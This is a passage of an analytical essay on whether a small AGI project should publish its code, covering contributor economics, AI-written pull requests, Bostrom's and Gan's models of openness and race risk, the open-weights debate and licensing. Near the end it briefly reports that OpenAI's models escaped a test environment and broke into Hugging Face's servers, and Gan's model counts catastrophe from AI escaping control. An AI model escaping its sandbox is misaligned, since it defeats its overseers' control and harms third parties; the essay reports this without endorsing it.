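Whether outsiders build tools for a system depends a good deal on how its owners treat them. Google released TensorFlow, a library for building and training neural networks, in 2015, and Facebook, now Meta, released PyTorch in 2016, according to *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (2024). According to a 2023 blog post by Hazy Research, a Stanford group, TensorFlow looked unbeatable when it came out, and the post's writer rewrote much of the group's code to use it. Researchers later moved to PyTorch.

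The writer, who admits this account may be unfair to Google, attributes the change to PyTorch's openness, its focus on making researchers productive and its team's willingness to listen. Google also entered a speed contest with its own models, software and chips, so it had to excel at all three, while the other entrants could combine work from Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others.

Both libraries were open source, so publishing code cannot explain why PyTorch won. If Hazy Research is right, the difference came from what the owners did afterward. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has spoken publicly about improvements that outside developers contributed to PyTorch. Meta handed PyTorch over to a foundation in September 2022.

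However, both libraries came from large companies that could pay engineers to help users. A group of ten can listen to users just as well, but every hour it spends on them is taken from research. Outsiders are also reluctant to build tools for a system that may be abandoned next year, and that risk is greater with a small project.

### Recruits, reputation and money

Someone who has contributed for six months already knows much about the project that isn't in the code, and the team has seen how that person works. Hiring them is less risky than hiring a stranger and requires less training. But large companies can hire the same people, and economists have long suggested that programmers contribute to open projects partly to raise their value on the job market.

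Reputation depends partly on timing. Liu, Kang and Yang (2026), in *Racing to Release*, analysed 66,935 models that developers had adapted from popular base models and posted on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Among models with similar numbers of downloads, one released 100 days later received roughly 10 per cent fewer likes. Models released in crowded weeks also received fewer likes. Likes measure popularity rather than quality. An unusual architecture faces less crowding than another variant of a well-known model, but it also has a smaller audience.

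Whether a good reputation brings in money depends on how the project is funded. A grant-maker or philanthropist may pay for public work. But a start-up that sells access to its system could lose its only product by publishing it, while a big company has other services to sell. One of Ye and Zhou's interviewees said that start-ups are unlikely to publish their models for this reason.

### What became of "no moat"

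In a memo leaked in May 2023, a Google researcher made the most confident prediction so far about small open teams. SemiAnalysis published the memo, which gave the researcher's opinion and not the company's, in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Two months earlier, the weights of Meta's language model LLaMA had leaked. Within about six weeks, outsiders had made it run on a laptop, adapted it for a few hundred dollars or less, and built chatbots that many people liked nearly as much as ChatGPT. They relied heavily on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small addition to a model instead of changing the whole model.

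The memo's author concluded that improving small models quickly would beat improving enormous ones slowly. The author also thought that neither Google nor OpenAI had a lasting technical advantage, and that open alternatives would eventually surpass OpenAI unless it changed its policy.

The prediction about tinkering was right. Hugging Face listed more than 2.5 million public models in February 2026, when Liu and colleagues collected their data. But the best open-weight models still trail the closed ones, so the prediction about the frontier has been wrong so far. Those open-weight models also come from companies that can afford large training runs, such as DeepSeek. Judging by the MIT study, giant models have not been a handicap either. Within days of the leak, Hazy Research correctly wrote that technical advantages were eroding but that advantages in business and resources would remain.

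The memo relied on comparisons of chat answers, some of them judged by GPT-4, a method it called suspect. Some of the small models had also been trained on ChatGPT conversations, so they could sound like ChatGPT without matching it on harder tasks.

The memo was more perceptive about who would gain from this work. It named Meta as the one clear winner, because outsiders were improving Meta's architecture for free and nothing stopped Meta from using the results. That is encouraging for anyone whose system becomes the common starting point, but the example is again a company with thousands of engineers.

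### Why models attract so little outside work

People who use open models rarely help to build them. Ye and Zhou compared about 1.4 million software repositories with about 1.4 million model repositories. Among popular models published by organisations, 79.55 per cent of the people who made changes belonged to the publishing organisation, 19.36 per cent worked for Hugging Face, and 1.09 per cent were outsiders. An earlier study found that outsiders made 56.7 per cent of the commits in company-owned software projects. The comparison is rough because the model figures are shares of people and the software figure is a share of commits, but that difference alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

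The interviewees gave several reasons. A programmer can read a change to a program line by line, but a change to a model's weights is just many altered numbers. Independent teams can't each take different layers of a transformer. Training runs are so hard to repeat exactly that an outsider may be unable to show that a change helped. Cost is the most obvious obstacle. One interviewee's company had invested more than $500 million in the previous year, 70 per cent of it in computing. Companies also keep their training data private, and it is hard to divide credit among those who supply data, computing power and ideas.

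Over 90 per cent of the participants in discussions about models came from outside the publishing organisation, but 40 per cent of the discussions were about problems using the model and 22.3 per cent were about its performance. The publisher gets some free testing but also has many questions to answer.

Ye and Zhou suggest publishing complete training recipes and using add-ons such as LoRA, which people can develop separately. Projects like OpenCog and the Thousand Brains Project already have parts that people can read and replace, so they can hope for the kind of help that open-source software gets. A small project that publishes only weights should expect almost no help with the next version.

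### What an open project costs to run

A public project needs documentation, tidy code, releases that install correctly and somebody to answer questions. Some of this work would be worth doing even if the code stayed private, since new staff also need documentation, but a private team needs less of it because colleagues can ask each other questions in person.

Reviewing contributions is harder to plan for. Agents have made it easy to write a plausible change, but somebody still has to decide whether it belongs in the system. In an unusual architecture, only the two or three people who designed it may be able to do that. Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 code reviewers in 31 countries, who did not reject AI-written changes on principle but wanted a clear reason for the change, a limited scope, real tests and a person who would answer questions and maintain the code later. When these were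 missing, the reviewer had to do the extra work.

In one study they cite, human reviewers went through 11.8 per cent more rounds of review with AI-generated code than with human-written code. Another study, of 294 projects, estimated that the acceptance rate for changes from one-time contributors was 18.18 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. In an older survey, about 30 per cent of rejected contributors said that the experience had discouraged them.

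The worst contributions are still concentrated in a few projects. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular projects for proposed changes that maintainers had labelled as AI "slop". They found 1,786 in only 76 projects. Half of those projects had fewer than five, while Hugging Face's Transformers library had 454. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 335 in July. The true number must be higher, because the search missed poor contributions that maintainers closed without using the word "slop". Even so, an obscure project is probably at greater risk of being ignored than of being flooded with poor contributions.

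Finally, publishing ends the project's exclusivity. The head-start model already includes the rival's shorter delay, so the remaining loss is the income the project might have earned from its secret. Harhoff and colleagues found little evidence that this income is usually large, because licensing brings most companies very little compared with their ordinary business. Start-ups that sell access to a model are an exception.

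### When the users are agents

AI agents also change who sees a project. In "vibe coding", an agent chooses and assembles open-source packages, and its user may never read the documentation or learn which packages it used. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) models how this affects the people who write the packages.

In their model, a developer pays to build a package before knowing how good it will be, and publishes it only if the expected reward covers the cost of packaging and maintaining it. The reward comes from people who use the package directly, since they notice the developer, hire consultants or buy extras. If v is the share of use that goes through agents, the reward per user falls from π₀ to

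π = π₀(1 − v)

Agents also make new software cheaper to build, which encourages developers. While only developers use agents and everyone else still visits the projects, more people start projects and the average quality of projects rises. Once ordinary users switch too, the lost reward outweighs the saving. With v at 70 per cent and Koren and colleagues' preferred values, agents cut the cost of development by about 12 per cent, enough to offset an 11 per cent fall in the reward, but the reward falls by 70 per cent. By their formulas, the number of published packages also falls by 70 per cent in the long run, and users end up about 36 per cent worse off despite having better tools.

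They cite Tailwind, a popular tool for designing web pages, as an example. Its creator reports that more people use it than ever, but that visits to its documentation have fallen by about 40 per cent since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80 per cent.

The paper's title overstates its result, which assumes that developers are rewarded only through direct use. In the same model, development would continue at its previous level if at least 84 per cent of developers' income came from sources such as grants or company contracts. An AGI project funded by grants is therefore less exposed than Tailwind. The model also treats each package as the work of one developer and leaves out contributions from users, but an AGI project still needs attention to find contributors. Someone who struggles with the documentation and asks questions may end up fixing something, which is less likely if an agent works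 through it instead. Attention is already scarce, since only about 10 million of roughly 125 million GitHub repositories have ever received a star.

I think AI-written contributions currently make publishing less useful for most small projects. They take time from the few people who understand the design. And if an outsider's agent can write a useful change from the public code, the project's own agents could usually have written it from the private code, so the project gains nothing from publishing except perhaps the outsider's computing power.

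A project might gain a lot from that computing power if it can score the contributions of other people's agents with a reliable automatic test, as the NanoGPT contest does. It will gain much less if it has to judge them by reading, unless agents also become trustworthy reviewers.

### An estimate for ten people

Suppose ten people each work 160 hours a month on a new architecture, for a monthly total of 1,600 hours. They published the code a year ago and have attracted a modest community. The numbers in the table are invented. A gain is the hours of work the team no longer has to do itself.

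| Item | Assumption | Hours a month |
|---|---|---|
| Regular contributors | 4 people, 30 useful hours each | +120 |
| Occasional contributors | 10 accepted changes, 3 hours each | +30 |
| Bug reports | 12 useful reports, 5 hours each | +60 |
| Independent tests | Experiments that others run | +50 |
| Compatible tools | Tools that others write | +40 |
| Recruits | One hire a year who needs three months' less training | +40 |
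| Documentation and tidying | Half of one person's time | −80 |
| Support | 80 questions, half an hour each | −40 |
| Reviewing regular contributors | A quarter of the hours they contribute | −30 |
| Reviewing everyone else | 40 proposed changes, 1 hour each | −40 |
| **Net gain** | | **+150** |

The project gains 340 hours and spends 190, so g is 150/1,600, or about 9 per cent. That is well below the 50 per cent it needed to keep its head start in the earlier example, and the 20 per cent it needed to finish first.

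Each regular contributor adds 30 hours and requires 7.5 hours of review, a net gain of 22.5 hours. The project would need 12 regular contributors instead of four to reach 20 per cent, and 33, more than three times its own staff, to reach 50 per cent.

The estimate of 9 per cent could easily be too high. If only half of the hours gained go towards what holds the research back, and the rest produce things like installers for other operating systems, g is about −1 per cent. If nobody notices the release and the team still keeps the documentation up to date, g is −5 per cent. An extra 120 worthless submissions a month, at half an hour each, would reduce g from 9 per cent to about 6.

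A grant would help much more. If the release persuades a funder to pay for two more researchers, they add 320 hours a month and g rises to 29 per cent, provided a private demonstration would not have won the same grant. The extra researchers work only for the project, whereas 300 of the original 340 hours come from code, bug reports, tests and tools that a rival can also use.

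## How publication affects everyone else and the speed of the whole field

The head-start model covers only one project and its fastest rival, but a public release gives the code to every other company, university, government and hobbyist at once. Some of them may use it to reach AGI sooner, and a few may use it to do harm. For everyone outside the project, these effects could matter far more than the months the project gains or loses.

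The philosopher Nick Bostrom made an early attempt to analyze these wider effects in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017). He uses "openness" mostly to mean publishing all relevant source code, algorithms and scientific ideas as soon as possible. He calls his conclusions tentative, and several depend on who is being open and how close advanced AI is.

### One developer's choice and a rule for everyone

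Bostrom distinguishes one developer's decision to be more open from a rule that pushes all developers to be more open, such as a law or a strong custom among researchers.

A general rule requiring publication would let researchers build on each other's results sooner and duplicate less work. But a company that has to reveal its discoveries earns less from them, so it may spend less on research. Bostrom traces this worry to the economist Joseph Schumpeter's work from 1942. Monopoly profits raise the price of today's products, but they also help pay for later inventions.

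Inventors would still have some reasons to invest. They would have a head start while others copied them, and some own assets that the invention would make more valuable. Bostrom gives the example of a mining company that finds a way to reach ore it already owns and profits even if every other mine copies the technique. He concludes that nobody can say in general whether such a rule would speed up AI or slow it down. Even a slight slowdown might be worth accepting, because people would get existing technology more cheaply.

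Bostrom thinks that openness by a single developer is more likely to speed up progress, because everyone else can still keep secrets and profit from them. However, he assumes that the developer would otherwise have spent the lost income on something with no effect on technology, which is doubtful for a small project. If the project gives up licence fees that would have paid for three researchers, the field gains the released work but loses what those researchers would have done. A project funded by grants loses less.

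Giving inventions away can slow a field down, at least in theory. Saint-Paul (2003), in *Growth Effects Of Nonproprietary Innovation*, modelled an economy in which philanthropists give away some inventions while companies develop others for profit. Goods based on the free inventions sell at cost and crowd out some of the companies' research. If companies cut back by more inventions than philanthropists add, the economy ends up with fewer overall. In the model, free inventions raise growth at first, and any harm comes later.

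Bostrom uses this model to show that a slowdown is possible for some parameter values, and he points to critics of the model. He still thinks a philanthropic funder would probably speed up progress more by supporting open science, at least for theory and methods. He is less sure about a free product that competes directly with commercial ones. By that reasoning, a small project's code for a new learning method will probably speed up the field, because companies can use it in their own research, while a free, finished assistant is more likely to take away their customers.

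Saint-Paul's *Information Sharing and Cumulative Innovation in Business Networks* later found a more favourable case. When each invention builds on earlier ones, a firm may gain by publishing because it expects to benefit from other firms' improvements. Under certain conditions, every firm in the network publishes, without any threat of punishment for those that don't. A small AGI project can hope for such improvements from universities and other small groups, but the leading AI companies mostly keep theirs to themselves.

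### Less time, closer rivals and no room to pause

Bostrom asks how openness affects two problems in the long term. The control problem is how to make a very advanced AI do what its designers intend. The political problem is how to get the people who control such an AI to use it for the common good.

If openness speeds up AI, there is less time to solve either problem. Safety research may also fall behind, because much of it would be public anyway and so gains less from more openness. But the benefits of AI would also arrive sooner. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today, and expects advanced AI to lengthen lives, has a strong reason to want it soon, since nearly 1 per cent of the world's people die each year. Someone who gives equal weight to future generations will care more about avoiding a catastrophe. Bostrom considers the effect on timing fairly weak, because he does not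 expect a little more openness to change when advanced AI arrives by much.

He worries more about a closer race. If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in computing power and data, and more of them end up near the front. Suppose making a system safe takes six months of extra work after the rest is finished. A developer that leads by a year can do that work and still be first, but one that leads by two months would have to give up its lead. The same problem arises if a safe version runs much more slowly than an unsafe one.

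A larger group of competitors is also more likely to include a reckless one. Suppose each developer independently has a 5 per cent chance of being willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards. The chance that at least one is willing is about 14 per cent with three developers near the front and about 64 per cent with 20.

A small project's release has these effects only if other developers were held back by not having the code. Releasing code for an architecture that doesn't work yet doesn't affect the race for now. Bostrom adds that if advanced AI is still far away, whatever developers publish today would probably have spread by the final stage of the race anyway. But in 2017 he described most leading developers as fairly open. They have since become much more secretive about how they train their models, so a good release may now add more to public knowledge than it would have then.

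A closer race also makes it less likely that one small group will control advanced AI and keep its benefits. But once everyone has the algorithms, computing power matters more, and rich companies and governments have most of it. Openness could therefore shift power from whoever makes the decisive discovery to those who are already powerful.

It may also help small groups, for a different reason. In a footnote, Bostrom gives a model that he admits is too simple to be realistic. Building an AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. The chance that n researchers have found all of them after y years is

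(1 − e^(−rny))^k

Suppose there are five key ideas, r is 0.001 and the researchers work for ten years. A group of 100 has about a 10 per cent chance of finding all five, while a group of ten has less than one chance in 100,000. If four of the ideas are already public, the chances rise to 63 per cent for the large group and 10 per cent for the small one, which is still behind but now a serious competitor.

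This is a strong reason for small projects to want an open field, but a much weaker reason to publish their own work, because they can read other people's papers whether or not they publish.

### A model in which complete openness slows the race

Bostrom expects openness to narrow the gaps between competitors and make it harder for them to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a case in which openness has the opposite effect: if every leading company immediately published every finding about AI capabilities, each would slow down to the pace they would choose together.

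The model covers what Gan calls the takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies each decide what share of their computing power to use for making AI more capable, while the share for safety research stays at 5 per cent. A catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them have at stake. Otherwise, one company wins a commercial prize, and finishing early improves a company's odds of winning.

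Delay gives safety research time to catch up. Gan calls the resulting fall in danger the value of a month, and a company accepts another month of delay only if this value exceeds a hurdle. For companies that race, the hurdle is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much an early finish improves a company's odds, and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three companies and a discount rate of 0.25 per cent, the first term is 0.75 per cent. The contest for the prize adds 7.5, which brings the hurdle to about 8.3 per cent a month.

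A racing company counts only a third of the danger that its speed creates, but it gets the full benefit of finishing sooner. Under a common rule, the companies count all the danger and none can win the prize by outpacing the others, so the hurdle falls to 0.25 per cent.

| Arrangement | Hurdle per month | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
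| Three companies race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, or complete and immediate publication | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 18 months and the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and chose κ to produce that share in the model.

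The 69 months are a result. Under a common rule, the companies do best by cutting that research to 0.06 per cent of their computing power, and the length of the takeoff period is then

12 × log₂(1 + 1.83 × √(50 / 0.06)) ≈ 69 months

The square root again reflects Gan's assumption that quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research. The 12 is the number of months a company takes to double its research capacity if its research share stays constant, since it keeps installing more chips. The 1.83 is chosen so that a 50 per cent share gives 18 months. Because of the square root and the growing number of chips, cutting the research share by a factor of more than 800 makes the period less than four times as long.

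If every company publishes all its research, the effect is the same as under the common rule. The companies all work from the same knowledge, so none can get ahead, and working faster no longer helps a company reach AGI first. Each company's research brings AGI closer and adds danger for everyone in the same proportion, so the company weighs progress against danger as the whole industry would.

None of this happens when one small project publishes its code. The large companies can use the code while keeping their own findings private, and they still compete for the same prize, so the racing hurdle does not change.

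The release might speed up the race. When Gan adds a fourth company with its own computing power to the model, all four put as much as they can into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe rises from 75 to 81 per cent. Gan does not model a small project's release, but the effect could be similar if published code turned another large company into a serious competitor.

Gan also lists several ways real publication falls short of the ideal. If findings come out late, their author has a head start until then, which partly restores the race. Companies also regain a reason to hurry if they keep some research private. The model leaves out foreign rivals, who can read the findings too, and doesn't cover what would make companies publish or stop them from cheating.

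The numbers depend heavily on the assumed danger. A common rule reduces the risk of catastrophe by 69 percentage points if the chance of catastrophe in the race is 75 per cent, but by 21 points if that chance is 25 per cent. The model includes only catastrophes caused by AI that pursues the wrong goals or escapes control. It omits the danger from criminals who use published findings, which makes complete openness look safer than it would be.

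The two analyses conflict less than they seem to, because each competitor in Bostrom's close race can still win by hurrying, while nobody in Gan's open industry can win that way. Bostrom also writes that developers who expect to share in the benefits even if they lose have less reason to put speed before safety. A small project can promise to share the benefits of its own success, but it can't make that promise for its large rivals.

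### Do open models slow AGI by cutting profits?

A different argument that openness slows AI drew wide attention in July 2026. It concerns open weights, which are a finished product, and applies much less to research code.

On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, a very large language model, and promised to publish its weights later that month. The next day Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, wrote on X that such models are "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex", or capital expenditure, which in AI goes mostly on data centres and chips. Another user, onusoz (2026), reposted Ball's remarks in full and commented sarcastically that nothing speeds up progress as much as cartels.

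In a June passage that Willison (2026) quoted, Ball explained that a leading company has only a few months after releasing a model to earn back its cost before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink. Suppose a company spends $3 billion on a model that earns $500 million a month until a free rival matches it, and nothing afterwards. The company makes a profit of $1 billion if the rival takes eight months, but if the rival takes four, it loses $1 billion and will have trouble paying for the next model.

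Chizhik (2026) reports in *The Cheap Model That Is Hampering AI Development* that Ball later distinguished the spread of AI from its development. He thought open models spread AI about as fast as closed ones do but slow progress at the frontier. In his original post, he also predicted that the state might end up paying for AI, which he called "full AI communism".

Nathan Lambert, who has built open language models, agreed with Ball about the slowdown but welcomed it. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he argued that strong open models leave the leading companies with less profit to reinvest and make investors less willing to fund them. He expected this to delay the most transformative AI, but he still expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be among the world's most valuable companies. In his view, the delay gives society more time to deal with new capabilities, and power is less concentrated in a few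 firms. Businesses can also adapt open models to their own needs, although he expected that to take a long time.

Others disputed the slowdown itself. Chizhik reports that Neil Chilson, a former official at the US Federal Trade Commission, objected to measuring speed only by how fast models improve, since solving real problems with them is progress too. His point about the benefits of AI is fair, but it doesn't address Ball's claim about the frontier.

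Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, answered more directly that free software such as Linux did not end investment in computing. Linux became the basis for Android and much of the cloud business, and companies earned their money from other things. Stout also thought that Ball's argument contradicted itself. If customers still pay for the best models, free ones are little threat, and if they don't, the best models were not worth the price. But a model can be valuable for four months and still not earn enough in that time to pay for its successor. Ball's argument is therefore consistent, though the size of the effect remains unclear.

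Open models could reduce spending on new training runs while increasing demand for chips to run existing models. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* points out that the computing power needed to run an open model costs money. Semafor's *Kimi K3 threatens AI business models* (2026) puts the price of the Nvidia chips needed to run the most capable version of K3 at several million dollars.

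The available figures do not settle the matter. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that companies were already moving to cheaper Chinese models before K3 appeared. In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?* (2026), Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, writes that open models do about a third of the world's AI work but collect only about four per cent of the money. That could mean that the leading companies have lost much income, or that much of this work would never have been done at their prices. Both Ball and Krikorian work for organisations with an interest in the outcome. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) complains that self-interest on all sides has taken over the debate.

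This argument applies poorly to a small project's research code. Customers can't replace ChatGPT with an unfinished architecture, so publishing one takes no income from OpenAI. If the code contains a method that makes training cheaper, publishing it may even help the leading companies earn more from each model.

Lambert gives an example of how quickly open research can reach the frontier. Researchers, many of them in universities, introduced a design called Gated Delta Networks in late 2024, and by mid-2026 leading models were using closely related designs. Moonshot says that K3's new architecture and improved training together made it about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor. The architecture accounts for only part of that gain, but this suggests that public methods speed up progress at the frontier, even if free finished models slow it down.

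### What a project cannot take back

The project can't recall code that other people have copied, and a correction reaches only those who choose to install it. The project usually can't see what people are doing with the system either. By contrast, a company that runs its AI on its own servers can watch for abuse, close an account or quickly change the system for everyone.

Krikorian writes that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this case against advanced open models to the US Congress in 2023. Krikorian answers that a company can cut off only its own customers, and that anyone it cuts off can choose from about two million open models. This is a good answer if those models can already do what the abuser wants, but not for the first release of a new capability, because the abuser then has nothing comparable to switch to.

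Careless users may cause more trouble than hostile ones because there are more of them. Suppose 50,000 people download a system, one in 10,000 wants to do harm, and one in a hundred would switch off a safety check because it slows the program down. That makes five hostile users and 500 careless ones. The added danger depends on what these people could have done without the release, and for most research code today, they could probably have done almost as much.

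The risk of misuse also depends on the kind of system. Volunteers and criminals alike can do little with a large language model's training code. But a system like Monty is cheap enough for volunteers to contribute, so criminals may be able to run all of it too.

Ball and Lambert agree that present open models add little danger. Ball wrote that models like K3 make the world slightly more dangerous, but not enough for people to notice, and he expected that to change as models improve. Lambert thinks the harm would be fairly small even if Anthropic published the weights of Claude Mythos, one of its strongest models. His reason is that open models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, which gives people time to discover what a new capability can do and prepare for it. He sees a serious risk if an open model is alone at the frontier.

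For a small AGI project, this means that publishing is safest while the project is behind. If its architecture works well enough to overtake the large companies, as Goertzel hoped, that release would be its most dangerous, because nobody would have had months to prepare.

Supporters of openness reply that defenders need powerful AI too. Stout argues that protection has to be everywhere because attacks can come from anywhere, and that a $200-a-month subscription cannot protect billions of devices. He says this is partly why the US defence research agency DARPA released the systems from its AI Cyber Challenge as open source. How well this works depends on the technology. A defender can patch a software fault within days, at least on machines that somebody maintains. Bostrom gives the opposite example of a microbe that is cheap to engineer but extremely expensive to protect against. If attack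 is that much easier than defence, every additional independent group with access makes a disaster more likely.

Publishing code can also expose its faults. Bostrom thinks outsiders may help more with safety than with performance, because developers can fool themselves more easily about safety. They soon notice when a system performs badly, but an unsafe one may seem fine for years. If many groups build on the same code, though, a fault in it may affect them all. Outsiders reduce this danger only if someone finds the fault and most users install the fix.

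Publishing a system at least prevents any single company from denying others access to it. But Krikorian thinks control is already moving from the models to the software around them, which determines what an AI application can see, remember and do. A company could build the most popular assistant on top of a small project's open system and make it hard for customers to leave, which would give the company most of the power even though the code was still free.

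Secrecy doesn't guarantee safety either, because a company that withholds its work can still lose control of it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's servers. Stout uses this to argue that the leading companies should secure their own systems before they ask governments to restrict other people's. The incident doesn't show that open release is safe.

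### When the project's gain is everyone else's loss

A release can therefore help the project and still make the overall outcome worse. In the earlier example, the code saved a large company six months. If publishing makes the project 60 per cent faster, the project's head start still grows from 36 months to about 39.

Now suppose a second large company is ten months ahead of the first in developing AGI and plans to spend six months testing its system before using it. It ignores the release because it is committed to a different design. The first company uses the code and saves six months, which cuts the leader's advantage to four months. The leader can no longer finish its tests without being overtaken, so it may skip some of them. The release has then made AGI more dangerous, even though the small project has gained three months on its rival.

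The reverse can happen too. Suppose the project publishes a tool that cuts those tests from six months to three. Both large companies adopt it within weeks, and the project loses the only product it could have sold. But the leader, which is four months ahead, can now finish its tests before its rival catches up.

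## Choosing what to publish, when and under which licence

A project can publish its tools and keep its core private, delay each release by a year, or attach conditions to the code. Any of these may slow a rival, but most also make it harder for outsiders to help.

### Which parts to release

Companies that build Linux into their devices have long faced a similar choice. Joachim Henkel analysed 268 survey responses from this field for *Selective revealing in open innovation processes* (2006). On average, firms revealed about half of the code they had developed. They published much of this revealed code voluntarily, and other firms gave them informal help with development in return.

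Customers had some influence on what firms revealed. According to LinuxDevices' *Munich/MIT Survey*, 12 of 13 respondents from component makers said the amount of revealed code had grown, and buyers were pressing these firms for the source code of their drivers, the programs that let Linux control a component. A chip maker can still sell its chips after publishing a driver, but an AGI project that publishes its core may have nothing comparable left to sell.

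Henkel concluded that the benefits of openness seem to outweigh the drawbacks when firms choose deliberately what to reveal. His survey shows that publishing part of a system can work, but the firms he surveyed were not racing each other to finish a single invention. The parts of an AGI project compare roughly as follows.

| Part | What it gives contributors | What it saves a rival |
|---|---|---|
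| Core: the learning or reasoning system | A chance to improve what matters most | Most of the work of reimplementation |
| Tools: viewers, data loaders, links to robots | Useful work that needs little knowledge of the core | Little, since a large company has its own |
| Tests | A quick check on whether a change works | A target for agents that copy the system |
| Weights | A model to use and adapt | A training run, which it can usually afford |
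| Data | A way to find errors and compare methods | Collecting and cleaning, which matters if the data are unusual |
| Logs and notes | Reasons for the design, and a record of what failed | Much of the trial and error that would slow it down |

Tools are the easiest part to release. Releasing weights attracts users but few collaborators. Ye and Zhou found more than 100 times as much interaction around software repositories as around model repositories.

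Tests help copiers as well, as the Bun rewrite showed, but withholding them does little good if rivals can run the original. *Cheap Reverse Engineering and What It Will Do* (Mandel, Choksi and colleagues, 2026) describes PhotoCraft, an AI-built imitation of Adobe Photoshop whose developers check it against hundreds of real Photoshop files. After about two weeks it reproduced 146 of 170 test files correctly, but the developers rated it only 25 to 35 per cent ready for daily professional use.

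Releasing a compiled program without its source also protects the code less than it used to. On a benchmark that Mandel and colleagues cite, GPT-5.5 fully reverse-engineered 4 per cent of unfamiliar programs. Four months later GPT-6 Astra managed 56.9 per cent, at about $13.50 each, even though it refused some of the tasks. A project that wants people to try its system without getting the code would have to run it on its own servers, so that outsiders can observe only the system's behaviour.

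Logs and notes are the hardest material to decide about, because they help both volunteers and a company's engineers avoid dead ends. Suppose good notes cut the company's absorption time from 18 months to 12. If the company works three times as fast as the project, the project's head start falls from 27 months to 18, and the project would have to become 67 per cent faster to restore it to 27. For the ten-person team in the earlier example, that would take about 47 more regular contributors.

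The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework grades AI releases by how complete they are. Its top class requires raw training data, log files and copies of the model saved during training, as Hatta (2026) explains in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*. That is a good standard for science, but a project that relies on tacit knowledge to hold off rivals would lose much of its protection by meeting it.

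A compromise is to publish instructions for running and changing the system, but show records of failed experiments only to people who have contributed for some months. Those people may later join a rival, but a company can't download what they know.

### How much a delay buys

A project can also publish its core late. If the released version is d months old, the company starts d months further behind and draws level when

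R(t − a) = t + d

so the head start becomes

t = (aR + d) / (R − 1)

With R = 3, a = 18 and d = 12, the head start rises from 27 months to 33. A year's delay adds only six months because, once the company understands the code, it gains two months' worth of work on the project every month. The same delay would add 24 months against a company that works 1.5 times as fast as the project, and about six weeks against one that works ten times as fast.

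Code that is old enough saves the company no time at all, because it could rebuild the current system from a description just as quickly. It reaches that age when

d = R × (reimplementation time − absorption time)

If reimplementation takes 24 months and absorption takes 18, the code has to be 18 months old. If absorption takes only six months, the code has to be four and a half years old, and few contributors would want it by then.

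Even a one-year delay makes outside help less useful, because people report errors the team has already fixed and their changes may not fit the current version. In the ten-person example, outside help made the project about 9 per cent faster. If a year's delay halves the hours gained but publishing takes the team just as much work, the project becomes about 1 per cent slower than it would be without publishing.

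Delaying publication still gives the project a longer head start, about 33 months compared with 28 if it publishes its current code. Keeping the code secret would give it 36 months. If a delay removed all outside help and the burden that comes with it, publishing current code would be better only if outsiders made the project at least 36 per cent faster. Few small projects can expect that much help, so a project that cares mainly about its lead should probably publish its core late or not at all.

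These figures assume a single release. If the project keeps publishing year-old versions and the company adopts all of them, the delay keeps the project ahead for four extra months instead of six. The company then overtakes it in month 28, compared with month 24 without the delay.

Publishing late also reduces the project's influence over what others build. In the forum discussion *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, a member describes running A3Wasteland, an open modification of the video game Arma 3. More than a hundred communities ran their own altered versions, and some made the game worse for players. The developer couldn't forbid this but could undo some of the damage through regular updates, because most communities wanted the newest features. People who have to wait a year for an update are more likely to follow somebody else's version.

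A team cannot take back code once others have it, so delaying publication at least gives the team time to test the system and change its mind.

### What the licence makes a large company do

The Thousand Brains Project released its code under the MIT licence in November 2024, according to Business Wire. This permissive licence allows almost any use. A company may change the code, build it into a closed product and sell that product without publishing any source code, as long as it includes the copyright notice and the text of the licence.

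*Our Licence and Patent Pledge Explained* gives the Thousand Brains Project's reasons for its choice of licence. The project wants the widest possible adoption and hopes that universities and companies will speed up the community's work. The licence suits that aim but does nothing to hold back a larger rival.

The GNU General Public License (GPL), a copyleft licence, also requires anyone who distributes a changed version of the program to publish its source code on the same terms. A company that runs the program on its own servers distributes no copies, so it can avoid this condition. The GNU Affero General Public License (AGPL) covers this case by extending the condition to changed versions that people use over a network.

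Even the AGPL does not make a company publish changes that it uses only internally. A company could improve the project's system in its own laboratories for three years without sharing its changes. It would have to share them when it launched a product built on the code, but by then it may already have overtaken the project. Copyleft is therefore more useful for keeping later products open than for helping the project stay ahead during the research.

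Changing the licence later can be difficult. A project that starts with the MIT licence can release its next version under the AGPL, but everyone may keep using the earlier version on the old terms. Moving from copyleft to a permissive licence normally requires the agreement of every copyright holder, which is hard to get after dozens of people have contributed.

### Patents reach further than copyright

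An open licence may not protect users from patents. Numenta, the company that started the Thousand Brains Project, holds patents on an earlier theory of the brain called hierarchical temporal memory (HTM). A post on its forum, *What are the patent and licensing rules for my HTM implementation?*, warned that these patents might apply even to a program written without any of Numenta's code. If a developer released such a program under the MIT licence, a company that used it might still infringe the patents.

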